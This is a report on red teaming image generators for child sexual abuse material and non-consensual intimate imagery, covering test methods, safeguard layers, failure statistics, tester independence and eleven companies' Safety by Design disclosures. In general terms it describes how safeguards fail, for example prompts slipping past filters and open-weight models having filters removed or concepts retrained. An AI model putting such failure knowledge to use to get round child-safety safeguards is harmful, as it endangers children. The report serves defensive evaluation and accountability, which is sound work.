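# Red teaming of image-generating AI for severe harms: internal teams and outside testers

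## What red teaming an image model for severe harms involves

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs imitate a misuser to find how an AI model or its safeguards fail. Companies that build image generators do it before release, and some repeat it afterwards, to learn whether a determined user could use the product to make images that nobody should be able to make. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that every major developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, and that the industry had no agreed standard for it.

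The severe harms tested for are mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM includes realistic AI-generated images that the law treats as CSAM. NCII means real or generated sexual images of a person who did not agree to them. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a wider category than CSAM and includes sexualised images of children that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Some tests also cover other gravely harmful imagery, such as extremist material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view abuse images, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024.

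### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model starts from a written description, called a prompt, and a field of random noise. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design used in the early Stable Diffusion models. One component turns the prompt into numbers, a second uses those numbers to remove the noise, and a third turns the result into a visible image. The model learns what words look like from captioned pictures, often billions of them. OpenAI's DALL·E also worked by removing noise, but the image generator in GPT-4o, as OpenAI (2025) explained at its launch, builds a picture piece by piece and can also transform a photo that the user uploads. Photo editing matters a great deal for the harms above because the uploaded photo already supplies the face.

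Because of the random start, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run, so one harmless result is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. If a prompt yields a forbidden image with probability *r* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, a formula that Creţu and colleagues use to express how hard a model is to misuse. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, a tester who makes a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that receives thousands of such requests will produce it regularly.

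### Where the safeguards sit

Developers place safeguards at several stages. They try to remove abuse images, and often pornography, from the training data. They can train the model further so that it refuses certain requests or no longer draws certain things. The remaining safeguards are built into the product around the model.

A system card is a developer's description of a model and the safety tests it went through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes these outer layers. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded photo, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. Behind these checks, OpenAI monitors use. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company compares images with digital fingerprints of known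 CSAM, runs a classifier over uploads to catch new material, and reports what it finds. In the United States, such reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Testers can attack the model with its filters off to learn what it is able to draw, or attack the whole system with every safeguard on to learn what would reach a user. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between testing early and testing late. An early version without safeguards reveals raw abilities but does not match what customers will get, whereas the released product matches exactly but is already in public use. Results for the bare model matter most with open weights, meaning model files published for anyone to download, run and alter, because whoever downloads the files can leave out the filters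 and nobody monitors their use.

In a hosted product, the filters may stop most of the harmful images. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce sexual images through the full Images 2.5 system. For the main model, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts, 10.4% produced a harmless picture, and 0.52% got a forbidden picture past every layer. These percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts, or some multiple of that. They don't measure what the model would draw with the blocking removed. The published categories have no line for child sexual abuse, although OpenAI mentions additional evaluations concerning minors. Compromising pictures of real people fall under "other".

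### Why the gravest harms need tests of their own

A developer testing for gore or hateful caricature can collect examples, run thousands of prompts, review the outputs and debate an acceptable failure rate. Nearly all of these steps are unworkable for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Making the worst outputs is a crime in many countries, even for a tester. Much testing therefore relies on proxy tests, which lawfully measure related abilities, such as whether a model can produce adult sexual content and, separately, realistic pictures of children.

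*Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety charity Thorn, lists further obstacles. No standard test set exists, because researchers are not allowed to hold the images it would contain. Offenders work together to get round safeguards. Viewing the material can traumatise testers. And since a single output is illegal and can harm a particular child, a failure rate that might be acceptable for cartoon violence is unacceptable here. The paper also considers the objection that stricter use of ordinary methods would be enough, since disinformation and extremist content raise much the same technical problems. Kale and colleagues reply that the legal limits sometimes force researchers to invent new techniques.

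That answer is persuasive for CSAM but less so for sexual images of adults, because in many places a tester can examine those directly with the help of a consenting volunteer. An image made with consent may look identical to NCII, so a filter that inspects only the image cannot distinguish them.

### Why clean training data may not be enough

An image model may be able to produce abuse images even if it has never seen one, because of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine separately learned concepts into an image unlike any in the training data. Ordinary users depend on this ability when they request something like a giraffe in a raincoat, which the model can depict even if nobody has photographed one. In the same way, a model that has learned about children from family photos and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

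Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with harmless images. They trained models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. Once the training set passed a certain size, the models produced images that combined the two.

To prevent models from combining the two, Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to the US standards institute NIST, advises developers to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a training set of billions. They then trained models on filtered data, using a child wearing glasses as the stand-in for illegal content. Filtering made this combination somewhat harder to generate.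 It gave limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models with open weights, since anyone with the files can train the missing concept back in, even after a perfect filter. The filtered models were also worse at generating playgrounds and young women.

The experiments used an older design and public datasets much smaller than the largest ones in use, so the exact figures may not carry over to a current commercial model, though the direction of the result is more likely to. An earlier group of developers did stop a model from drawing people by removing every picture of a person from the training data, but few customers would want such a product. Removing CSAM from the training data is necessary, but someone still has to test what the model can do.

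### One round of testing

A round begins with choosing which risks to test. The developer's staff usually choose first, because they have seen early results and know what the new version adds, and outside experts may then add other risks. The team writes down what will count as a failure, takes legal advice, and decides what to do if an illegal image appears by accident. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by the Tech Coalition, an industry body, describes a reporting template the group created for such accidents. The template lets a company tell NCMEC that the image came from a test, so that investigators understand there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind.

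The next step is to decide which version of the model the testers will see. Developers save a model at many points during training, and each saved version, or checkpoint, may differ from the one that goes on sale. The testers then try to produce forbidden content and record each prompt, the output and its severity. Analysts often express the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical exercise using 10,000 prompts on a single harm, content about eating disorders, would require 12 people and 143 working days.

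The developer then decides whether to retrain the model, add filters, hold back a feature, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. Experts told Ofcom that firms find the problems difficult to fix and sometimes skip the fixes because they are eager to release. Developers do occasionally hold a product back after testing. OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small trials showed a high risk of misuse.

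After the repairs, the team should repeat its earlier attempts and add new ones, since fixing one failure can leave similar ones in place. Thorn recommends new rounds of testing throughout development. Results also become outdated quickly as new models come out, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### Testing by hand and by machine

In manual testing, people write the prompts and judge the pictures. They can follow a hunch, notice an odd result and change course, so they find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. But they are slow: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid crowdworkers. One of Ofcom's interviewees also said that reviewers stop seeing clearly after about 20 hours of material.

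Automated testing uses one program to write prompts and usually another to judge the results. It can run enough tests to give a meaningful failure rate, but it is weaker at finding new kinds of attack. The judging program also makes mistakes. One developer told Ofcom about a classifier that mistook belly buttons for sexual content. Many teams have people find a weakness and then use software to produce thousands of variations on it.

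Child abuse imagery is hard to judge because an accurate classifier needs real examples, which few organisations are allowed to hold. Thorn suggests connecting the generator directly to a classifier, so that the tester gets a score and never sees the image. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to assess, without generating anything, whether someone has specialised a model for abuse imagery.

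Coverage is the share of realistic misuse that a set of tests reaches across harms, languages, features and model versions. A large number of attempts doesn't guarantee good coverage, since ten million variations on an English prompt leave photo editing and every other language untested. Counts of failures can also mislead. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs is a much higher failure rate in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million, and that a company may report more failures simply because it has become better at finding them. The Coalition serves technology companies, which benefit from a lenient reading of their failures, but its arithmetic is sound. Good scores also depend on the number of attempts. The main Images 2.5 model scored a perfect 0.00% for extremist content, but the percentages OpenAI gives for that category fit a set of only 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. A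 system that failed on one prompt in twenty would still get through 39 prompts without a failure about one time in seven.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own employees see a model earliest and know it best. Some developers also pay an external vendor, a firm or charity that tests the model under contract, or invite individual experts. OpenAI set up a network of specialists for this in 2023. Others offer bounties, which are payments for each vulnerability found. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, did this for its new AI features through the firm HackerOne, and gave the hackers about a hundred descriptions of images to try to generate, drawn from its own rules.

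Charities and police know the most about the offences, but the law does not always let them use that knowledge. In the United States, as Kale and colleagues explain, hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold abuse images but not to test whether a model can make them. Police are allowed to run such tests but can lack the money or the technical skill. In Britain, the government has moved to let designated bodies test models, and the IWF has offered to serve as an independent auditor.

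The last group is researchers with no contract. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and people who probe a model uninvited risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts. Computing power and data can also be scarce, though *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more of either may make some audits possible even when a company refuses to open up its model. Such work remains rare. Ofcom found that developers, deployers or evaluators they had hired did most red teaming.

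### Six questions about independence

Independence is how free testers are from the developer in selection, pay, scope, access and publication. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which concerns AI agents, ranks four arrangements from least to most independent: self-review, a second team in the same organisation, a separate firm paid by the company under test, and a true third party such as a regulator. A single ranking cannot show that a tester is independent in some respects but not others. Six questions cover these respects separately, and the last is about power as well as freedom.

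1. Who chooses the testers? A developer can pass over the people most likely to embarrass it.
2. Who pays? A vendor that hopes for a second contract has a reason to be agreeable. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an early standard for AI evaluations, AEF-1, requires testers to disclose financial dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a fund that would stand between the payer and the evaluator.
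3. Which version do the testers get, and with what access? An old checkpoint or a missing feature can make a careful test irrelevant.
4. Who sets the scope? Testers seldom find failures in areas they have no permission to enter.
5. Who may publish? If only the developer can, outsiders see the results it selects.
6. Can a finding stop a release? Without that power, a tester can only advise.

A tester can be outside the company and still not be independent, as this invented case shows. Larkmoor is about to launch an image generator with photo editing. It hires Fenwick, a testing firm with real expertise and no shares in Larkmoor. Larkmoor chose Fenwick, pays it, and will award another contract in the spring. Fenwick gets two weeks with last month's checkpoint and can only enter text prompts, because the editing feature is not ready. The contract lists the harms to test and gives Larkmoor the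 final word on publication. Fenwick finds some failures, Larkmoor fixes most of them, and the product launches on schedule with photo editing included. The announcement accurately says that outside experts tested the model for child safety. Fenwick did honest work, but Larkmoor set the terms, and the public does not know that photo editing, the riskiest feature, went untested.

An internal team at Larkmoor with authority to postpone the launch would have been less independent than Fenwick but might have protected more people. A researcher with no contract could have chosen the scope and published everything, but could not have started until the product was on sale.

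## The Safety by Design commitments: what eleven companies report

The widest public account of how AI companies test for child safety comes from Safety by Design, a voluntary scheme that Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024. All Tech Is Human is a nonprofit that works on the social problems technology creates. Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* lists ten signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined that July. According to Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a brochure for AI developers, Thorn convened leading AI companies to develop the scheme's principles, which suggests that the signatories helped write them.

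Safety by Design has nine commitments, three each for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. Companies could sign the principles alone or also accept a longer list of specific measures. In the commitment on testing, companies promise "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of their models throughout development to find out whether the models can produce CSAM or CSEM. They also promise to test within the law and use the findings to improve the models. The testing commitment sets no minimum number of attempts, requires no outside tester, and lets each company keep its results private.

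Under a separate commitment on hosting, a company should assess its own model's potential to generate abuse imagery before putting it online, for example through red teaming or phased deployment (releasing a product to a few users first and watching what happens). On a literal reading, a company could meet this commitment without red teaming the model.

The signatories also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reporting every three months (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). Only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted that schedule. The other eight, including all the largest companies, chose to report once a year.

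### How Thorn compiled the annual report

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the year from April 2024 to April 2025. It was the first report for the eight companies that report annually and the fourth in the series. Each company could answer a survey from Thorn, supply links to reports it had already published, or do both. Thorn followed up some survey answers with an interview. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links, while Anthropic and Google did both.

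Companies that answered the survey could also choose a gap analysis for some or all of the commitments. In a gap analysis, Thorn compares what a company says it has done with what it promised. Under the testing commitment, Thorn published a gap analysis for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. It published none for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, so the lack of listed shortcomings for those four companies doesn't show that they met the commitment.

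Even where a gap analysis exists, it relies on the company's own account. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit what the companies told it. When they write that they see no gap, they mean that a company's description of itself matches what it promised.

### Developers that describe their own tests

Anthropic gives the most detail about who does the testing. Its own child safety experts lead the work, and it trains the employees involved to test responsibly and to report and preserve any CSAM they come across. It also commissions tests from outside specialists. The results go to the fine-tuning and safeguards teams, and Anthropic says the results have sometimes led it to change its classifiers, usage policy or plans for testing later models.

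The company reports that it stress-tested 100% of its models for both CSAM and CSEM. However, between 15 April 2024 and 31 March 2025 it neither trained nor released a model that could output images, video or audio, so the tests can only have covered text, which might include sexual stories about children or help with grooming. Those are serious harms, but the figure is not evidence about image generation.

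Meta's entry is more relevant here because the company offers image generation. Meta says it tests its models for child sexual exploitation and for violations close to CSAM, and uses further training and other measures to address the problems it finds. It adds that US federal law limits what it can test, because even attempting to create CSAM is a crime. Meta still believes its testing is "highly effective" at finding weaknesses and protecting against CSAM.

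That belief seems hard for an outsider to check. Meta can have only indirect evidence about the worst outputs, and the entry does not describe that evidence. Meta does not report the number of models, attempts or failures, or identify the testers. It also cites an acceptable use policy for its open models that forbids exploiting children, but a policy does little to restrain someone who has already downloaded the files.

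In its two-sentence entry on testing, OpenAI describes a layered approach that includes post-training, red teaming and safety models, and says it applies to all its image, video, audio and text models. Only red teaming is clearly a form of testing, since post-training changes a model's behaviour and safety models screen inputs or outputs. OpenAI has published much more elsewhere about the outside experts it invites. Google is the only company in the report to say how much testing it did. It reports evaluating more than 19,000 prompts and over 700,000 responses in 2024, though these cover text and other media as well as images.

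Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic AI video for film studios, admits that it does not test regularly. In July 2024 Portnoff graded its progress on the testing commitment as "Not started". By January 2025 the company had carried out two dry runs and planned to begin regular testing early that year. The annual report, published in October 2025, still listed regular testing as missing and repeated the early 2025 target, which had passed months before.

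Metaphysic can reasonably argue that it needs red teaming less than the other companies do. It trains on footage from studios, which must warrant that the material is legal and obtain the consent of the people shown. Human moderators review all incoming material and all model output, and only employees can use the models, so there is no public product to misuse. Some risk remains because an employee could misuse a model and the company's sorting tools make mistakes. Metaphysic says its sexual-content detector is about 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools perform worse. Two red teaming exercises are too few to show what a model can do when that sorting fails.

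### Companies with no image model of their own

Mistral relied on another firm, Black Forest Labs, for image generation, so its tests cover its own text models and multimodal models, which can take in images but not create them. The tests are automated and use internal and external data. Mistral says it assessed 100% of newly hosted models for CSEM before making them available, and that it usually releases a model to 5% of users before everyone else. It had not yet adopted comprehensive external red teaming, and was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before settling on a single process.

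Thorn found no gap between Mistral's description and the testing commitment, but it listed two gaps under the hosting commitment. Mistral had not gone back to assess older models that were still available, and it had not confirmed what its image supplier did to prevent abuse. Users could make images through Mistral's service, but the testing commitment refers to "our models", and the image model belonged to someone else.

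Civitai's entry has a similar problem on a larger scale. Civitai runs a website where people share large numbers of image models they have made or adapted. It says it has no models of its own to red team because it develops none, and Thorn again saw no gap in testing. But under the hosting commitment, Thorn reported that Civitai did not assess newly uploaded models for abuse capabilities before publishing them and had no process for assessing those already on the site.

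Civitai acknowledges that, without formal stress testing, it may be slow to detect dangerous models. It relies on automated review of tags, filenames and sample images, and on user reports. Since signing up, it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce AI-generated CSAM or CSEM, and had let 15 of them back after changes, but the number of such models it missed is unknown. The company had tried using dedicated processors to run fixed prompts through models and scan the results automatically, but lacked the hardware to do this for the whole site. It expected to start a trial version later in 2025. Civitai may have had more untested image models than any other signatory, although someone who read only the testing entries would conclude that the commitment had little to do with it.

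Invoke lets customers generate images with models from elsewhere, either on its hosted service or through open-source software. It says it has no models of its own to test, but it did red team its filter for abusive prompts, running the new system alongside the old one before switching over. The company doesn't publish the results. It says it has yet to find a case where the filter let an abusive prompt through and the user went unreported. But Thorn lists detection of abusive outputs among the measures Invoke had not yet put in place, so the company might never find out if an unusual prompt got past the filter and produced an illegal image.

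### What Amazon's own reports add

Readers have to follow links to find what Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI report. Microsoft and Stability AI have published more about their testing in other documents, but Amazon's reports contain very little about it. In its report for 2025, Amazon says that it designs and tests its models to reduce the risk of exploitative content, and that it isn't aware of any of its models generating CSAM. It does not say who ran the tests, how many there were or how they worked. Amazon also says that, for consumer products, it will "test our systems to prevent inappropriate use or model outputs". That sentence was already in the 2024 report, as Amazon published it.

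Amazon gives slightly more detail in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, where it says that both outside vendors and its own experts red team its models. But that document concerns thresholds for critical capabilities, so it is poor evidence about child safety. Amazon also says it knows of no abuse images from its models, but a company could truthfully say this even if it had barely looked.

The table brings together what the eleven companies disclose about testing in the annual report and, for Amazon, in its own documents.

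| Company | Who tests | How often | Number given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and commissioned specialists | Every deployed model | 100% of models | Number of attempts, failures; no image models in the period |
| Google | Not stated in detail | Before public release, with further tests afterwards | Over 19,000 prompts and 700,000 responses | Failures; separate figures for images |
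| Meta | Not stated | As part of model development | None | Attempts, failures, methods |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | None | Nearly all details |
| Metaphysic | Not stated | No regular schedule | Two trial exercises | Results; regular testing |
| Mistral AI | Internal, mostly automated | Before hosting new models | 100% of newly hosted models, for CSEM | Older models; the supplier's image model |
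| Civitai | Nobody, as it builds no models | Not applicable | None | Tests of the models it hosts |
| Invoke | Not stated | Before switching prompt filters | None | Results; tests of image outputs |
| Amazon | Vendors and internal experts for general safety | Not stated | None | Child safety methods, attempts, failures |
| Microsoft | Links only | Links only | None in the report | A testing entry |
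| Stability AI | Links only | Links only | None in the report | A testing entry |

None of the testing entries includes a failure rate for an image model.

### What "100% of models tested" leaves out

A company's report that it tested 100% of its models means that somebody tested each one at least once. That has some value because it rules out a model that went on sale untested, and Metaphysic could not have made the claim. But the percentage doesn't measure how much testing the company did or what it found, so a developer whose model failed half its tests could still truthfully report 100%.

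Suppose two developers each release one image model. One tests its model with 50 prompts and the other with 50,000, and neither gets a forbidden image. Both have tested 100% of their models. If the prompts resemble those of real misusers, the first developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%, while the second can say it is below about 0.006%. In a million such requests, failure rates at those limits would produce about 58,000 and 60 forbidden images, respectively.

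Even with the number of attempts, an outsider would still need to know what the tests covered, which proxy tests the developer used for CSAM, how many failures occurred and how serious they were, and whether the developer repeated the tests after fixing the failures. The word "model" is also vague, because a product can gain a new feature or checkpoint without changing its name.

The companies produce counts when they moderate content and report it to the authorities, but most give only a percentage, or no figure at all, for their testing. Civitai told Thorn that it had detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexual content about children. Invoke reported 3,302 to NCMEC, and Anthropic counted 859 uploads of CSAM.

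Companies have good reason to keep their prompts and any unrepaired weaknesses secret, since those details could help offenders. That reason is much less convincing for withholding the total number of attempts, the languages and features covered, or the date of the last test. Google published two totals without revealing any prompts.

### When to test again, and how to read the result

The Tech Coalition, to which several of these companies belong, published guidance on both matters in 2026. *Transparency reporting for generative AI* states that the coalition's member companies fund it and that it takes no money from governments or NCMEC. Amazon has a seat on its board. The guidance is best read as the industry's view of how others should judge it, although much of it is sensible and some would be demanding to follow.

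The Tech Coalition recommends red teaming before release and says companies may repeat it when a model, a feature or a connection to another product changes materially. Companies should also watch for misuse after launch and use what they learn in the next round, because safeguards can weaken as the product around them changes. The coalition sets no fixed interval and does not define a material change, so each company decides for itself. Its reporting guidance does encourage companies to disclose what level of update triggers a new evaluation, which could let outsiders hold a company to its own rule. In the annual report, Anthropic comes closest to stating such a rule. It says it evaluates every model it deploys, but it doesn't say what happens when an existing model changes.

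The coalition's main warning about results is against using raw totals. Its example of 500 harmful outputs is a failure rate of 50% if there were 1,000 attempts, but 0.005% if there were 10 million.

Failure rates can mislead too. Suppose experts wrote the 1,000 prompts by hand, choosing the ones they thought most likely to succeed, while a program produced the 10 million by making small changes to crude requests that any filter would catch. The gap in failure rates would then reflect the prompts more than the systems. The coalition notes that manual testing is generally not meant to be statistically representative, and it advises readers to ask what a company tested, how and why, and what it changed afterwards. Without those answers, the results support weaker conclusions, and comparisons between companies that test in different ways call for caution.

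By that standard, the annual report supports very few conclusions about testing and no ranking of the companies. The coalition worries that people who fixate on the number of failures will discourage companies from looking for them. The concern is legitimate, but at present it is mostly hypothetical for the companies in Thorn's report, because their testing entries give no failure counts.

Amazon's reports to NCMEC show how a raw total can mislead. Amazon and its subsidiaries reported suspected CSAM 64,195 times in 2024 and more than a million times in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 reports were about images and videos Amazon had collected from the web to train AI models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, the head of NCMEC's reporting system, calling the volume "really an outlier".

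After human reviewers checked the material, Amazon announced that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 training-data reports were false positives. It withdrew them, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases, or about one in 250. Before the full-year correction, Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explained that companies meant different things when they ticked the reporting form's generative AI box. Without further explanation, nobody could tell whether a report concerned an old abuse image found in training data or a new one that a model had made.

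The Tech Coalition now encourages companies to report material found in training data separately, and to do the same for material from red teaming. Otherwise, a company that starts testing more thoroughly could appear to have a surge in abuse by its users.

### Thorn as publisher and vendor

Thorn sells testing to the same kinds of companies whose commitments it reports on. Its brochure for AI developers offers "child safety red teaming", with expert assessments and recommended fixes, and quotes a customer who valued three months of the work. The brochure also cites Thorn's role in bringing the AI companies together as a reason to hire Thorn. *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company*, Thorn's page promoting the service, includes an endorsement from a manager responsible for child safety at OpenAI.

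Thorn has ties to other signatories as well. Anthropic's entry in the annual report mentions only "outside subject matter experts", but a footnote cites the company's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, which names Thorn as one of the experts it works with on child safety. In its own report on child safety, Anthropic says it used Thorn's advice about signs of grooming to update its classifiers. OpenAI scans images with Thorn's detection software. Amazon uses the same software in its photo service and supplies Thorn with computing credits. Invoke blocks harmful models using a list Thorn maintains, and Mistral formerly used Thorn's image-matching service.

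So Thorn has reasons to avoid offending these companies, which are its customers or supporters and could leave the voluntary scheme. The published record does not show that this softened its findings. Thorn listed several shortcomings for Invoke, which uses its tools. Anthropic and OpenAI received no gap analysis, but neither did Google or Meta, and the analysis was optional, which is enough to explain all four cases. Making it optional may be a bigger weakness than the financial ties, because it let the companies under review decide whether Thorn would publicly compare their conduct with their promises.

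There is also a practical argument for the double role. Few organisations understand both image models and the people who abuse children, and Thorn's testing work presumably helps it ask better questions. An organisation with no ties to the industry might be more independent but know less. However, the reports contain the companies' own accounts and do not present Thorn's findings as a paid tester as evidence, so readers cannot tell from them whether Thorn's private tests agreed with those accounts.

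Thorn (2025) presents the reports as only one part of a three-part strategy for accountability. The reports are meant to inform the public and create pressure where necessary. Technical standards should make third-party audits possible, and work with policymakers should lead to technically realistic laws. In *Safety by Design* (2025), its summary of the first year, Thorn argues that outside assessments reach further than internal ones and reveal what a company's own team may miss. It calls for partnerships between public bodies and companies so that such testing can happen lawfully.

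The record of public pressure so far is mixed. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai did not check the images its hosted models produced. By January 2025 Civitai had introduced automatic checks, though it put their accuracy at only 75% to 80%. Thorn also noted in July 2024 that Civitai did not assess models before hosting them, and repeated the point in January 2025 and in the annual report. Pressure may work better on cheaper fixes, though it may not have caused the improvement at all. Pressure has had even less chance to work on the companies that declined a gap analysis, because there is no published list of things for them to fix.

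Standards are developing slowly. A working group at the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, voted in September 2025 to send a draft on child safety in AI to ballot. That December, Thorn (2025) published a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and repeated its hope that standards would make third-party audits possible. An auditor would still have to decide what to measure. Besides the missing test data and the legal limits, Portnoff's conference slides, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2025), list the dependence on prompting as an obstacle to finding out what a model can do.

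### After the first annual report

Thorn does not appear to have published a second annual report covering 2025 to 2026. The first came out about six months after the period it covered, so the second would have been due in October 2026 on the same timetable. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), from August, lists research, events and the 86 companies using its detection products, but does not mention another round of progress reports. Thorn had already said that annual reporting would cover the companies that chose to take part.

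Without a new report, readers depend on what each company publishes itself, which can be very general. In May 2026 the video-generation company Runway said that it closely followed Thorn's principles and that before release it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible to identify and resolve potential vulnerabilities" (McDowell 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*). The same words appear in Google's entry in the annual report. Runway says it sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025 but gives no figures for its tests.

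## Google: testing mostly inside the company

Google's totals for child-safety testing come from its own *Progress update* (2025), a paper on AI and child sexual exploitation published that April, six months before Thorn's annual report. *Progress update* describes a set of more than 19,000 adversarial prompts, which are requests written to make a model break its rules. To build the set, staff drew on subject experts, synthetic prompts and intelligence reports about offenders, and they targeted risks they already knew about. Some prompts were requests for text that would help with grooming, and others were requests for sexualised images. Google evaluated more than 700,000 responses through these exercises in 2024.

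That is about 37 responses per prompt. Google may have run the same prompts on several models, rerun them after each repair, or sampled each one many times. It doesn't say which, and the answer affects what readers can conclude from the total.

Google's own paper describes an approach that "includes red teaming", while the entry that Portnoff and Simpson published describes one that "may include" it. The softer wording is probably a mistake or legal caution, since Google reports red teaming in the model cards for its recent image generators.

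### Separate teams, one employer

The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) gives more detail about who does the testing than the other model cards from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Imagen 4 makes pictures from written descriptions. During development, Google checked it for violence, hate and sexual content, and reports that it did as well as its predecessor or better. Then, in a step Google calls assurance, specialised teams designed and ran tests of content safety, including child safety, independently of the developers. The red teaming was done by "specialist internal teams" and "recruited internal participants", who were presumably employees from other parts of the company.

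In the last step, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed all the results and made the release decision. Outside testers rarely have that power. The card gives no example of the council refusing or delaying a model, so readers can't tell how it uses its authority.

Google's other image generators belong to its Gemini family and go by the nickname Nano Banana. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), on Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), on Nano Banana 2, describe the testing in almost identical words. Specialist teams do the human red teaming, evaluators from outside the model development team run the assurance tests, and Google holds ethics and safety reviews before release.

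Neither card says where in the company the red teamers work. Google is clearer about this for models that produce only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the red teamers work outside the model development team, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) says they work in the company's Trust & Safety organisation. The same people may well test the image models.

A separate team is better than having developers check themselves, because its members don't have to find fault with their own work. But they still work for the same company as the developers, and that company wants to launch the product. According to the text-model cards, the red team passes "high-level findings" back to the model team. If it withholds the exact prompts, the developers can't train the model to pass that particular test, so the next round would be more informative. Google doesn't say whether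 this is the purpose.

### What outsiders contribute

In 2023 and 2024 Google commissioned reports on child exploitation from an outside intelligence provider. Several covered how offenders were using or planning to use generative AI, and Google says it used the reports to update its adversarial prompts. After releasing a model, the company keeps watching for new tactics, for example through intelligence vendors or social media monitoring, and tests for those it finds. It also works with the IWF to understand new forms of abuse and with Thorn on best practice.

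All of this can improve the choice of tests. An intelligence vendor that reads offenders' forums will know about tactics that an engineer would not think of. But Google's paper doesn't make clear whether the vendors ever attack the model themselves or only supply information about offenders. Google also chooses and pays the vendors, and it describes the reports it commissions as internal.

In a general account of its AI safety work, Google (2025) states that both internal and external teams red team its AI systems. The Imagen 4 card mentions only internal red teamers. Google DeepMind's page for Nano Banana Pro reports red teaming and evaluations for child safety but doesn't name who did them. Outside specialists may have tested these models for sexualised images of children, but neither document shows it.

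### When a new round begins

Google commits to testing every model before its public release. For products built on a model, a risk assessment before launch determines which have child-safety risks serious or new enough to need specialised tests. If the assessment wrongly rates a product as low-risk, that product could miss the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

Moving a model into another product can also lead to more testing. On the Imagen 4 card, Google says it expects further tests as the model enters products, and describes separate safety reviews for each application. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the latest update of the Nano Banana 2.1 card to 6 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google began moving the model into Google Pics, a tool for creating and editing images, on 16 November. The card therefore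 can't include the results of any final checks on the November version.

Google does not state a fixed interval for retesting a model already in use, or define how large a change must be to require retesting. Its published totals cover 2024, before the model cards for Imagen 4, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 came out.

### Precise scores for pictures, none for child safety

The Nano Banana 2 card has detailed results for image quality. Google DeepMind had people compare images from different models side by side and turned their choices into Elo scores, a kind of rating borrowed from chess. It reports nine scores, with margins of error, for skills such as editing a character or making an infographic. The model scored 1,031, plus or minus 7, for restyling an image. The card has no score for child sexual abuse material, which is first on its list of content that the safety policies aim to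 prevent.

For more on safety, the card refers readers to the underlying text model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports safety numbers from automated tests of written answers, including answers about pictures that a user supplies. These tests don't cover the pictures a model makes. Each number is also only a percentage-point change from the previous model, so a fall of 2.3 points in unsafe answers could mean a drop from 2.4% to 0.1% or from 40% to 37.7%.

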